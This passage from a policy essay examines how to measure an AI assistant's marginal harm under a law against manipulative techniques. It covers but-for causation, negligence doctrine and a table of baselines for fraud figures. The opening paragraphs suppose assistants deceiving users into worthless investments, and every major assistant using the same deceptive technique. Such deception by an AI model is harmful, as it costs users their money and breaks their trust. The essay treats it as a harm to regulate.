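The reading that seems to fit the Act's text best compares the person's decision with the one they would have made if the same assistant had not used the technique. The Act prohibits particular techniques rather than assistants in general, and it requires that the technique appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. For example, someone whom an assistant deceives into buying a worthless investment would probably have kept their money if the assistant had answered honestly.

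Measuring harm against what rivals already do would make the prohibition weakest where manipulation was most common. If every major assistant used the same deceptive technique, each developer could argue that its users would have made the same decision with a competitor. Regulators and courts have not settled whether developers may use this comparison, and it may be hard to show what someone would have decided.

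### Causation in court

Koessler and colleagues suggest that a risk limit for AI should at least require causation, which the but-for test described earlier can establish. They add that requiring only causation would include a huge number of cases where a model contributed only slightly, so the limit might cover only direct effects. Harm to users or by criminals would then count, but harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI would not.

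Courts may depart from the but-for test when several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. In a 1920 Minnesota case similar to the earlier example of the merging fires, the court accepted that a railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fire alone would have done the same damage. American courts have widely followed this approach.

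For most users of an assistant, the rival has not caused any harm. It is only a backup cause, like a second assassin who never fired. Courts generally don't excuse someone who caused an injury just because somebody else would have caused it later, although this can reduce the damages.

In negligence cases, courts usually ask what would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care, not if the defendant had been absent. If A's developer carelessly left out a safeguard, a court would ask what would have happened if A had included it. A rival's model would matter only if the person would have suffered the same harm even with the safeguard, for example by switching to the rival because of it.

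These rules determine who must pay for an injury that has already happened. They don't show how much an assistant raises a national fraud rate or what would happen if it were withdrawn. A developer could be liable to one user even if its model had no effect on the total number of injuries.

### Reporting several baselines together

A developer would not have to choose a single baseline if it published several. For the company in the fraud example, the figures would be:

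| Baseline | Extra frauds | What the figure can help justify | What it cannot justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistants | 270 | Rules that cover all assistants | Blaming this company for all 270, or expecting its withdrawal to prevent them |
| Rivals' current assistants, but none from this company | 70 | Keeping or withdrawing this company's assistant | A claim that the assistant is safe, or that rules for the whole industry would achieve little |
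| Rivals' assistants and this company's old model | 10 | Choosing between the old model and the new one | A claim that the company as a whole does little harm |
| The new model with stronger safeguards | 40 | Requiring those safeguards | A prediction of what withdrawing the assistant would do |

The second row depends on each person's next-best alternative, so a comparison with one named rival usually can't replace it.

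Developers would have to choose the baselines before seeing the results. Koessler and colleagues argue similarly for setting risk limits in advance, because companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. Companies could also agree on one date for the baseline without AI, or a regulator could set it, so that the baseline would not move with each release.

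Some of these figures would be very uncertain, so a company should publish a range for each. It can test its old and new models directly, but it has little information about how people use rivals' assistants, and nobody can observe a world without AI. In the fraud example, a range of 100 to 500 for the first row would be less precise than a range of 5 to 15 for the third, but it would still show that the two figures measure very different things.

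A company that published all four figures could still advertise only the smallest. A regulator could require any public claim about marginal risk to name its baseline and also give the increase over a world without AI. The company could still say that its update added only 10 frauds, but it would also have to report the increase of 270.
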